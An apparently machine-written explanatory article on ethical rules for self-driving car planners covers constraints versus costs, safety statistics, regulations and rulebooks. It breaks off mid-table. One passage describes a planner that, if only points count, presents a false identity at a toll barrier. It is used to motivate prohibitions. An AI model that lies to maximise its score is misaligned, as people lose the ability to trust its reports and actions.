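# Ethical rules for self-driving car planners: danger, responsibility and the limits of symbolic constraints

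## What a self-driving car's planner decides

The planner is the part of a self-driving car's driving software that chooses the car's next movements. *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* (Lim and Taeihagh, 2019) places it between perception, which gathers information about the surroundings, and control, which works out the steering angle and speed needed to carry out a decision. The planner passes the control software a trajectory, which is a path over the next few seconds with a position and a speed at each moment.

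Much of the writing on the ethics of self-driving cars deals with unavoidable crashes in which the software has to choose a victim. These cases are modelled on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. Goodall, in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), thought such puzzles useful for testing theories, but pointed out that a vehicle also makes ethical decisions when it distributes the risks of driving among the people around it, which it does on every trip, whether or not it crashes.

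### One decision, from sensors to steering

Suppose a self-driving car travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) on a two-way street where traffic keeps to the right. Fifteen metres ahead, a cyclist rides at half that speed. Another car, 100 metres away, approaches in the opposite lane at 10 metres per second. A solid centre line, which drivers may not cross, separates the lanes. Engineers call the self-driving car the ego vehicle to tell it apart from other traffic.

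A self-driving car first senses its surroundings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each sensor on its robotaxis adds. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, gives the three-dimensional shape of the street. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speeds even through rain or fog. The car uses this data to build a description of the scene, including the positions of the cyclist, the oncoming car and the line on the road.

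The system then forecasts where everyone will be over the next several seconds. The forecast is always uncertain. The cyclist will probably ride straight on, but might swing out around a pothole. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) uses a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of probability around it.

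Their planner then runs a loop that illustrates the general method. It generates many candidate trajectories from the car's present position, such as braking and following the cyclist, holding speed and passing inside the lane, or pulling out across the line, with variations on each. It sorts these into four levels of validity. Within the best level that contains any trajectories, it scores each one by adding up terms for risk (roughly, how likely a collision is and how much harm it would do), lost time and discomfort, and picks the one with the lowest total. If no valid trajectory is left, the planner scores trajectories on risk alone until a valid one appears.

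In the street scene, the car doesn't have time to overtake the cyclist if it pulls out at once. Going from 15 metres behind the cyclist to, say, 15 metres in front means gaining 30 metres at a speed difference of 5 metres per second, which takes six seconds. The car and the oncoming car are closing at 20 metres per second and will meet in five seconds.

What counts as safe also depends on what the car can see. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe planning as minimising an objective function while keeping the car within a set of safe states. That set shrinks when something blocks the view, since another road user may be behind it. On a blind bend, for example, the car should not pull out just because the opposite lane looks empty.

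So the car brakes and follows. The control software carries out the first moment of the chosen trajectory, the sensors take new readings, and the planner chooses again. If it does this every tenth of a second, a time step common in simulations, it makes dozens of decisions before the oncoming car passes. Overtaking is then physically possible, and the painted line is the only remaining reason not to do it.

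Some systems split planning into layers. Lim and Taeihagh distinguish mission planning, which picks the route, from behavioural planning, which picks a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and motion planning, which works out the movement in detail. A behavioural planner can be a piece of logic that chooses from a short list of named manoeuvres using yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the line is solid or the opposite lane is empty. A motion planner works with distances and times. The effect of an ethical rule depends on which layer applies it. "Do not overtake across a solid line" rules out a manoeuvre, whereas "leave the cyclist a metre and a half" changes the path. If the behavioural layer selects "keep to the lane" and the motion planner has no rule about clearance, the car can still pass too close to the cyclist without leaving its lane. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner has no separate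 behavioural layer, and chooses between following and overtaking by comparing trajectories.

### How ordinary driving distributes danger

Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide is passing a cyclist in a lane 3.25 metres wide, and the cyclist's outer elbow is one metre from the kerb. If the car's left side is exactly on the centre line, the car clears the cyclist by 35 centimetres and clears an oncoming car of the same width, in the middle of its own lane, by 68. Any extra room the planner gives the cyclist reduces the gap between the two cars by the same amount. Contact with the cyclist would hit an unprotected body, while contact with the oncoming car would be metal against metal but at a much higher closing speed. Following the cyclist avoids both, but it delays the passenger and everyone behind and leaves the cyclist with a car close behind, so every option puts some risk or burden on someone.

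*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) cites a Google patent for a car that shifts sideways within its lane according to the traffic. The patent covers two different ethical policies. The car might move away from a truck to protect itself, even if that brings it nearer to a small car, or it might leave more room for whoever is most vulnerable.

Krügel and Uhl also surveyed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany. Each participant saw a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and slid the car left or right to where they thought it should drive. The instructions said that a collision was very unlikely, became more likely as the gap narrowed, and would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a crash, but people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers. They did so just as much when asked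 to imagine themselves riding in the self-driving car, even though any move off centre raised their own risk. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was not statistically significant. This may be because participants were told that every crash would kill everyone, which made a cyclist no more vulnerable than a driver.

Simulations show how much the designer's choice matters. Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners through 2,000 traffic scenarios: one that ignored risk, a "selfish" one that minimised risk to its own car, and an "ethical" one that weighed the risk to everyone. Among the hundred highest risks for each group of road users, those to the planner's own car were about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, while those to pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside the car were markedly lower. The two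 planners differed less clearly in the harm caused by simulated crashes, and there were few crashes to compare. Unlike real traffic, the simulated traffic also never reacted to the car.

A car and a cyclist face different risks from the same encounter, because the cyclist would be hurt far worse in a collision and may know less about what the car will do. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that estimates the danger from each side separately. In 683 simulated scenarios, when the planner balanced the car's risk against everyone else's instead of counting only the car's, the car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk and the risk to each other road user fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. A third setting, which ignored the car's own risk, did worst for traffic as a whole because it put the car in so much danger.

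None of this establishes which distribution is right. A planner is aligned if it gets the car to its destination and its choices match stated ethical requirements, which people must first agree on. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) presented nearly the same street scene to 18 specialists in automated driving: solid double yellow lines, a cyclist at half the car's speed, an empty opposite lane, and a passenger with a meeting to get to. Several expected the car to stay behind the cyclist because its makers program it to obey the law. But a number of the specialists thought it *should* cross the lines, and only one, the group's only legal specialist, said outright that it should stay behind. Safety was cited as a reason both for and against overtaking. Overtaking is risky, but a car trailing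 a cyclist makes the rider nervous and holds up traffic, which some of the specialists also considered dangerous. Eighteen interviews can't establish the right answer, but they suggest that "drive safely" is too vague to be a requirement.

Suryana and colleagues hold the car to a broader standard, that its behaviour should respond to the human reasons relevant to the situation. A stated requirement is narrower, and people other than its writer can check a trajectory against it.

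### Constraints and costs

An engineer can put a requirement into a planner in two main ways. A hard constraint removes a trajectory from consideration whatever its other merits. A weighted cost leaves the trajectory in and makes it less attractive. Take the scene again just after the oncoming car has gone by, with invented scores for three candidates (lower is better):

| Candidate trajectory | Risk | Delay | Discomfort | Total |
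|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cyclist | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Pass inside the lane, 35 cm from the cyclist | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Pass across the line, 1.5 m from the cyclist | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

If there is no penalty for crossing the line, the car crosses it. The car still crosses if the penalty is under 2.5, but follows the cyclist if it is higher. If the line is a hard constraint, the option in the last row is ruled out however empty the road is, and the car follows the cyclist.

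Suppose the designers halve the weight on risk, perhaps because passengers complain about slow trips. Following now has a cost of 4.5 and passing inside the lane has a cost of 4, so the planner, with the line still a hard constraint, takes the 35-centimetre gap. This obeys the road marking but puts the danger on the cyclist. A second hard constraint, a ceiling on risk, would rule out this pass whatever the weighting. Geisslinger and colleagues include such a ceiling, and illustrate it with a car that stays behind a group of cyclists because overtaking would exceed it. They leave its value for society to decide.

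In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) warn against replacing constraints with enormous weights on the most important considerations. When one penalty is orders of magnitude larger than the others, the calculation can become numerically unstable and produce abrupt or extreme commands. But with enough hard constraints, the car will eventually face a situation where no trajectory satisfies them all, and it still has to do something. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which normally holds like a hard one but becomes a very high penalty when no trajectory can satisfy it.

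Gerdes and Thornton compared hard and soft lane boundaries in a simulation of a two-lane road with an obstacle in the car's lane. With hard boundaries, the car braked to a stop, and it and the obstacle together blocked the road. With soft boundaries, it passed on the left if the road was a passing zone and nothing was coming, or used the shoulder if that was safe. They would keep collision avoidance as a constraint and treat most traffic law as a cost, because human drivers already do so, for instance when they cross a double yellow line to get past a double-parked van. They concede that the idea of a machine built to bend the law is unsettling. Treating the law as a cost also raises the question of how large the penalty should be, which no traffic code specifies.

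The choice between cost functions and constraints has a long history in philosophy. Consequentialism, whose best-known form is utilitarianism, judges an action by its results. Deontology judges it by whether it respects duties and prohibitions, even when breaking them would lead to a better result. Gerdes and Thornton match consequentialism to cost functions and deontology to constraints. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), Goodall had already noted that consequentialism appeals to engineers because a computer can easily maximise a number. He also noted a hazard of deontology, which is that a computer would apply duties literally. A car under an absolute ban on hurting people might not brake before a collision, because braking would give its passengers whiplash first. Goodall expected automated vehicles to need a mixture of theories. The ceiling on risk already combines the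 two, since the planner calculates it from expected results and enforces it as a prohibition.

### Written rules and learned driving

Engineers can write every rule and weight described so far by hand. A symbolic rule states its conditions explicitly, so that a person can read them and a program can check them. For example, the rule "If the centre line is solid, keep the whole car to the right of it" depends on the predicate "the centre line is solid". A predicate is a named condition that is true or false of the scene. A learned driving system instead gets its behaviour from training on driving data. It learns how much room to give a cyclist from examples, and that clearance may not appear anywhere in the system as a number that someone could look up.

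*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the traditional design as separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, which makes faults easier to trace and parts easier to replace. Newer end-to-end designs train these stages together because, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a perception module can score very well at detecting objects and still not supply what the planner needs. That survey also calls "end-to-end" an overloaded term, and many systems described that way keep a good deal of internal structure.

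Planners can also be trained with an ethical aim. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) tests a system called EthicAR behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road, with dense traffic in the opposite lane. When a standard version of the planner was 3.2 seconds from hitting the cyclist at current speeds, it steered out to the side. The car was then no longer on course to hit the cyclist, but it was forcing its way past with traffic coming towards it. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist throughout.

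Commercial systems mix the approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model that turns sensor data into predictions and candidate trajectories, while also keeping explicit representations of objects and roads that other software can check. A separate onboard layer tests each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. A solid centre line can therefore affect both which trajectories the model proposes and whether they pass the check. But Waymo calls the checking layer "AI-based" too, so even there the rule about the line may not exist in a form that an outsider could read.

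## Why explicit ethical rules are proposed

Waymo's cars may be driving without any rule about danger that an outsider could read, so the proposal to write such rules needs justification. The usual argument is that test driving alone cannot prove a planner safe enough, that people can inspect and debate a written rule, and that official bodies have already published ethical principles that somebody has to turn into software.

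### Testing by mileage

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out the first premise as a calculation in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wrote the paper at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, to introduce Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of safe distances and of responsibility for collisions. They put the death rate for human drivers at one per million hours of driving, and assume that society will accept machines only if the rate falls a thousandfold, to one per billion hours. Demonstrating that lower rate on the road would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles per hour.

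The distance is so long because a record without deaths proves little when deaths are rare. A car that kills at the human rate has about a 37% chance of driving a million hours without a death (0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times), so it would often pass a test of that length. Cutting that chance to 5% takes a test three times as long. By the same reasoning, the thousandfold target needs about 90 billion miles without a death, so 30 billion is a low estimate.

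Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the count restarts whenever a line of the planning code changes. Engineers can retest perception software on old recordings, because the software doesn't affect what was recorded. They can't retest a planner this way, because if a new version pulls out earlier than the old one, the drivers around it will react differently, and the recordings don't contain those reactions. A simulator could supply them, but one that matches reality for the old planner may not match it for the new one. For example, the new planner might have a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of making an odd movement that confuses human drivers, and the simulator's builders probably never modelled that confusion.

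The paper's safety target is the most doubtful step in its argument. The paper borrows it from aviation standards and the fatality rate of airbags, and notes that one in a billion per hour is the chance of a wing coming off an aircraft in mid-air. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, similarly told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that robotaxis must be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. Regulators, however, have settled on roughly the level of a competent human driver. Showing that a car matches the human death rate would take 30 million miles of driving by the paper's own arithmetic, and Waymo passed that distance long ago.

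### What Waymo's record answers

Waymo's safety data hub covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove with nobody at the wheel in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, the cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (841 fewer) and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (55 fewer). They also had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists.

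Outside researchers found a similar pattern over fewer miles. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. In Austin, its crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, based on a small sample. The institute could not make this comparison for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

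This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have so far injured fewer people than human drivers would have. But the cars have driven less than 1% of 30 billion miles, and at five million miles a week, Waymo would need more than a century to drive the rest.

The record also does not settle the question of deaths, which the RSS calculation addresses. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. At the RSS paper's rate for human drivers, there would be about nine deaths in 271 million miles, which might well be enough for a comparison. The real rate on these streets is presumably lower than the paper's round number, so a comparison requires more miles. Waymo has tried to make up for the lack of data by simulating fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software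 avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had set off the collision, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. But a reconstruction has to assume how the other driver would have reacted to a different car, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the hardest part of a simulation to check.

The comparison counts all human drivers in those areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A regulator who asks for the standard of a competent driver is setting a harder test. Waymo tests its collision avoidance against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but it cannot give a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The hub also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has few miles and where California has since barred its driverless cars.

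Reimer objects that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing while the miles accumulate. Waymo answers that safety researchers routinely pool versions, as when they study automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers, and that most of its miles are recent. This is a fair reply to the claim that the count must restart after every change, since a small edit rarely makes the software drive in a completely different way. But pooling gives an average over past versions, and a regulator has to decide about the next one. Waymo itself tests each new version against a set of acceptance criteria before release, rather than relying on its mileage record. It defends this process in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

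Mileage can show that a fleet has been safer than human drivers, but it isn't enough to show that new software is safe. That is a reason to want further argument about how the planner behaves, but not yet a reason to base that argument on ethical rules. A proof that a planner obeys a rule also needs evidence, because it relies on assumptions about, for example, how hard other cars brake.

Ethical rules cover risks that crash counts leave out. If a car passes 35 centimetres from a cyclist without hitting them, the cyclist has borne a risk, but the count stays the same. Waymo's totals also combine crashes that its cars caused with crashes that others caused. Nearly half of its injury crashes (88) were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, where responsibility depends a good deal on which vehicle was in front. Waymo leaves out fault because it regards that as a legal question. The closest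 substitute for data on fault is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

### Rules that people can read

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that if a self-driving car kills someone, "we need to know the reason". Suppose a planner has a written rule to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres, and its car clips one while overtaking. Investigators can check the recorded data against the rule to look for the cause. The software may have failed to detect the cyclist or misjudged the gap. A higher-priority rule, such as avoiding an oncoming car, may have overridden the clearance, or the car may have kept its distance until the cyclist swerved. Each cause would need a different repair and may put the blame on a different person. With a learned planner, investigators can replay the scene with the cyclist moved slightly and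 watch how the output changes, but they may find no point at which the system applied a minimum distance.

In *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) think that companies using deep-learning systems will struggle to explain accidents in court and to learn from them. Such systems are also hard to correct, because removing bad examples from the training data can disrupt behaviour that was fine before. With a written rule, an engineer can simply change a number from 1.5 to 2. Gros and colleagues want human control to come "before the loop", meaning that people decide at the design stage which values the car should serve, because nobody can intervene in decisions that take a fraction of a second.

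The public can also debate the numbers in a rule. Cyclists' groups and taxi firms can argue over 1.5 metres in a way that they can't argue over the weights of a neural network. RSS contains such numbers, and its inventors wanted industry and regulators to settle them early. Outsiders have reason to take an interest, according to Lim and Taeihagh, because a system that learns from data can pick up correlations that put more risk on some pedestrians than on others, for example by age or sex, and because companies have commercial motives to favour certain road users. Anyone can read a written rule and check whether it mentions a pedestrian's age.

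People who read the rule can't see whether it works equally well for everyone. A neural network that processes camera and lidar data normally determines whether the condition "a cyclist is ahead" is true. If the network recognises cyclists later at night, the rule protects them less at night, even though it is worded the same for all cyclists. Gros and colleagues accept that symbolic methods handle raw sensor data badly and that a large base of explicit knowledge takes a lot of work to maintain, and they recommend a hybrid of the two approaches. Lim and Taeihagh mention critics who doubt that transparency is enough to explain very complex algorithms and who fear that regulating the design of these algorithms would hold back innovation. The doubt about transparency also applies to written rules once several hundred of them interact.

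Waymo's cars, which depend heavily on a learned model, now crash far less than people do. This weakens the 2024 argument by Gros and colleagues that deep learning would not generalise to the endless variety of situations on the road. The argument about explanation doesn't depend on that claim, and it doesn't require the planner itself to run on rules. As Gros and colleagues point out, testers can drive a learned system past pedestrian crossings and check its behaviour against a written requirement to stop.

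### Official principles and binding standards

The third premise is that governments and standards bodies have already said what they want. Germany's ethics commission on automated and connected driving published twenty rules in 2017. They put the protection of people above all considerations of usefulness, and allow damage to property or animals if it prevents injury to a person. If a crash is unavoidable, the rules forbid distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, or offsetting one victim against another, though they accept that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In 2020 a group of experts advising the European Commission made twenty recommendations. One was that self-driving cars might have to adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, so that those people don't have to adapt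 to the cars.

To translate this into software, programmers have to make decisions that the texts don't contain. Slowing down near children distinguishes people by age, which is presumably welcome outside a school and forbidden once a crash is unavoidable. A programmer therefore needs an exact condition for when a crash becomes unavoidable, but the planner's forecasts give only probabilities. The German rules also permit general programming that reduces injuries. A planner that minimises the expected number of injuries does this, but in a particular emergency it may steer towards one person to spare two, which looks very much like offsetting victims.

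The international standard ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), deliberately leaves ethical decisions to manufacturers. It offers guidance on what designers should consider, but sets no requirements for the outcome of those decisions and recommends no technical method. Companies can certify themselves against it. Only one of its thirteen headings for driving policies concerns unavoidable collisions. Others include behaviour within a lane, changing lanes, negotiating with others and yielding to emergency vehicles. A later chapter covers how to build a set of rules, including exceptions, violations and safety margins. The standard applies to vehicles at Level 5 on the industry's scale of automation, which can drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. IIHS notes that no such vehicle exists yet.

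Binding law came later. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, and that they were expected to enter into force about a month later. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human, record safety-relevant data and keep monitoring performance on the road. Minutes on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs describe the drafts as relying more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules as a beginning but warned against treating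 them as definitive validation of the technology.

Britain and China have chosen nearly the same yardstick:

| Rules | Required level of safety | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving | At least that of a competent human driver | Adopted in June 2026 |
| British statement of safety principles | At least that of careful and competent human drivers | Draft, due before Parliament in 2027 |
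| Chinese standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles | That of a qualified and attentive human driver | Approved, in force from 1 July 2027 |

The British government published its draft principles in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), and will use the final version to decide which vehicles may go on public roads. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The law firm DAC Beachcroft lists ten draft principles, the first of which is to follow traffic law and the Highway Code. China's standard is its first mandatory one for vehicles that drive themselves under set conditions, with a person ready to take over (Level 3) or without one (Level 4). The system must also avoid unnecessary risks to passengers and other road users, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026).

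The Highway Code shows that some requirements are harder to translate into checks for a computer than others. It lets drivers cross a solid white centre line to overtake a cyclist who is doing 10 miles per hour or less, if the road is clear. The cyclist in the earlier street scene is doing 5 metres per second, or just over 11 miles per hour, so on a British road the car would have to stay behind. A computer can easily check the cyclist's speed. To check that the road is clear, it needs to know how far ahead the road must be clear and whether the car can see that far. Judging whether driving is "careful and competent" requires much more, and the specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether a car in nearly the same position should cross the line.

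GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises an addition to the UN guidance that Britain proposed in May 2026 to address this gap. Under the proposal, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the idea of a competent and careful driver. They could compare the vehicle with a model of a reference driver or list the behaviours expected of it. Only the list looks much like a set of written rules, and even then the planner could be a neural network that behaves as the list requires. The main objection to the third premise is therefore that official principles create a need for explicit criteria, but an assessor can apply those criteria from outside, and nothing obliges the manufacturer to build them into the planner. Advocates of rules can answer that an outside test samples a limited number of situations, whereas a constraint inside the planner applies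 to every trajectory it considers, although the value of this depends on how good the constraint is.

### Crash dilemmas and ordinary risk

Some critics accept most of this but think the ethics of self-driving cars has focused on the wrong problem, because situations in which a car must choose whom to hit are too rare to design for. By Waymo's figures, its cars had roughly 180 injury crashes in 271 million miles. If we guess that one in a hundred of these involved a real choice between victims, the fleet would have faced about two such choices. Over the same distance, at 30 miles per hour and ten decisions a second, its planners would have chosen a trajectory more than 300 billion times.

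Even a rare choice is a policy, because a company writes or trains its planner's response in advance and copies it into every car, whereas a human driver in an emergency reacts by instinct. The better argument against designing for dilemmas is that the car would seldom know it was in one. It would have to be confident that a collision was unavoidable and about who would be hurt in each case, while still having enough control to choose between them. The German commission concluded that programmers cannot standardise decisions in true dilemmas between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question, and that the technology should prevent such situations from arising. The European experts proposed that a car's behaviour in a crash should follow from the same principles that govern how it distributes risk in ordinary driving, such as how much room it gives a cyclist. This is close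 to Goodall's position.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that in normal driving a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, for example by slowing down or keeping a longer distance around cyclists. They hold that ethics, in the sense of weighing one person against another, is needed only when these claims conflict, as in an unavoidable collision or a risky manoeuvre that sets the passenger's safety against someone else's.

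The disagreement is about what counts as safe. If safety is a threshold, then a car that gives the cyclist a metre and a half and the oncoming driver a metre is safe for both, and ordinary traffic contains few conflicts. The conflict is constant if safety is a matter of degree, because any extra space for the cyclist is taken from the oncoming driver. Treating safety as a matter of degree fits the physics better, since the probability of a collision doesn't drop to zero at any particular distance. But an engineer still has to choose a distance, and a threshold that the public has agreed on is easier to check than a continuous trade-off.

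Evans and colleagues also reject the idea of an ethical machine. They argue that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them and cannot calculate a value such as dignity. Their example is a coffee machine that decides by itself whom to serve. If it always serves young men and never old women, the people in front of it have good reason to call the result discrimination, even though the machine has no opinion about either group. The designer's job is to restrict what the machine does so that people find it minimally harmful and socially acceptable. By contrast, the introduction to ISO 39003 says that machines will probably never possess ethical judgement, but three sentences later calls it critical to define this element and impart it to them.

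Explicit rules are still needed even if we reject the idea of an ethical machine. In the method Evans and colleagues propose, human experts first mark which features of a scene matter ethically, such as whether a person is the car's passenger. The planner then applies a decision procedure to those features. In their example, it could be told to put the safety of child pedestrians ahead of the passengers' safety or comfort. They present the choice among such instructions as a question of what society will accept, and they designed the method to accommodate several moral positions. The designers still have to choose one and write it down before the car can use it.

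## How ethical rules are written and ranked

Suppose designers want a self-driving car to leave cyclists 1.5 metres of room. They could prohibit passing any closer, which works as a hard constraint and removes every trajectory that does so. An obligation removes every trajectory that lacks a required feature, such as a full stop at a stop sign. The designers could instead put a numerical value on the outcome, which works as a weighted cost, or use a violation score, which measures how far the car falls short. A pass at 0.35 metres would score 1.15 metres. Because rules conflict, the designers also need priorities, which determine, for example, whether leaving room for the cyclist ranks above or below staying in the lane.

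### Prohibitions and points

Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru (2020), in *Explaining ethical planning using ASP*, show how much a single prohibition can change. Their self-driving car has to get its passengers to hospital as fast as possible. It can take a slow side road or a highway with a toll barrier, where it has to present an identity. It gets a fine if it presents its own identity and pays nothing if it lies by presenting a false one.

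The planner stores the situation as a list of facts, such as where the car is, whether the barrier is open and whether the car has lied. Each action has conditions and effects. Driving onto the highway requires an open barrier, for example, and presenting the false identity opens the barrier and makes "the car has lied" true. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends with the car at the hospital. The designers give 10 points for arriving, 5 for using the highway, −6 for a fine and −2 for a lie, and the planner adds them up:

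| Plan | Arrival | Highway | Fine | Lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side road | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Highway, own identity | 10 | 5 | −6 | 0 | 9 |
| Highway, false identity | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2 | 13 |

If only points count, the car lies. If the designers add a rule that the car must never be in a state where it has lied, that rule excludes the false identity, and the side road wins by 10 points to 9.

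A bigger penalty would also prevent the lie, but only for a particular set of numbers. If the penalty for lying is 5.5 points, the false identity scores 9.5 and the side road wins. On an urgent trip, though, the designers might value the highway at 20 points, and lying would then score 24.5 against 24 for paying the fine. Raising the fine would also make lying more attractive. The prohibition works whatever the other numbers are, but it has no exceptions. If roadworks closed the side road and the barrier accepted only the false identity, the car would have no permitted way to reach the hospital. A follow-up paper, *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (2021), presents a more flexible method that lets designers state preferences among ethical features and translates them into soft goals, which a standard planning program tries to meet but may leave unmet.

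*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) handles urgency with an adjustable setting called the degree of morality, or morality level. In the paper's example, a hospital robot delivering blood finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which takes time, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. The robot has two values, never to do anything dangerous and, ranked below that, never to annoy anyone. It also has the goal of arriving without delay. At level 3, both values outrank the goal, so the robot asks. At level 2, which might suit an urgent delivery to a surgeon, the goal outranks the rule against annoyance, so the robot sounds its horn unless it is near the theatre. At level 1, the goal would outrank even the ban on danger, so Grandi and colleagues would restrict this robot to levels 2 and 3.

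A planner also has to judge whole plans, as Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel argue in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, because a step can look better or worse by itself than the outcome it leads to. In the hospital example, driving to the toll carries no penalty. But a car at the barrier can't return to the side road, so if it may not lie, it has to pay the fine and ends up with 9 points instead of 10.

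Lindner and colleagues found that the amount of computation such judgements take depends heavily on the ethical principle. Under a simple deontological principle, a plan is permissible if none of its actions is bad in itself, so a program only has to check each action once. Under a do-no-harm principle, the program has to check whether leaving out some of the actions would have avoided a harm. Since harm can come from a combination of actions, it may have to try every subset of them, and a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets. This problem is co-NP-complete, and no known method avoids such rapid growth in computation in the worst case. Because the utilitarian check compares the plan's result with every state the agent could have reached by any other plan, it is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe to be harder still.

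These results apply to open-ended planning. A car's planner usually avoids the explosion by scoring a fixed set of candidate trajectories, and it can find the best of a thousand candidates with about a thousand comparisons. However, its choice is only the best of those candidates. If none of them leaves the cyclist enough room, the planner will not find a better trajectory outside the set, even if one exists.

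### Rulebooks

Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy by degrees. This is a serious limitation on the road, where passing a cyclist at 10 centimetres is far more dangerous than passing at 1.4 metres, though both break a 1.5-metre rule. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) instead score how badly a plan violates each rule. They developed the method at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv, and used it on the company's cars.

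In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies fully and higher for worse violations. An outcome is the whole course of events, including the movements of other road users. Designers can choose the function freely. A rule for a 45 km/h speed limit could give 1 to any outcome in which the car exceeds the limit, but then slowing down again wouldn't improve the score of a car that had to speed for a moment. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone will still brake. Their method has no separate category for impossible situations, so if every outcome is terrible, the car takes the least terrible one.

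A rulebook is a finite set of such rules together with a priority relation. For any two rules, one may rank above the other, they may rank equally, or the rulebook may leave them unranked relative to each other. Mathematicians call this kind of relation a preorder. It requires only that every rule rank at least as high as itself, and that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. A partial order is a preorder in which no two different rules tie.

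The priorities among rules then produce an order among outcomes. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y*, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. Two outcomes are equally good only if they have the same score on every rule. Censi and colleagues prove that this order is consistent, so the planner can't rank *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*.

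If the rulebook ranks all its rules one above another, the result is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary, where a later letter matters only if all the earlier ones are the same. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that a weighted sum corresponds to the other extreme, where every rule has equal rank.

Censi and colleagues illustrate all this with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and has four trajectories to choose from. For simplicity, three of the four rules give only 0 or 1:

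| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: stop at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| *b*: pass close to it, inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
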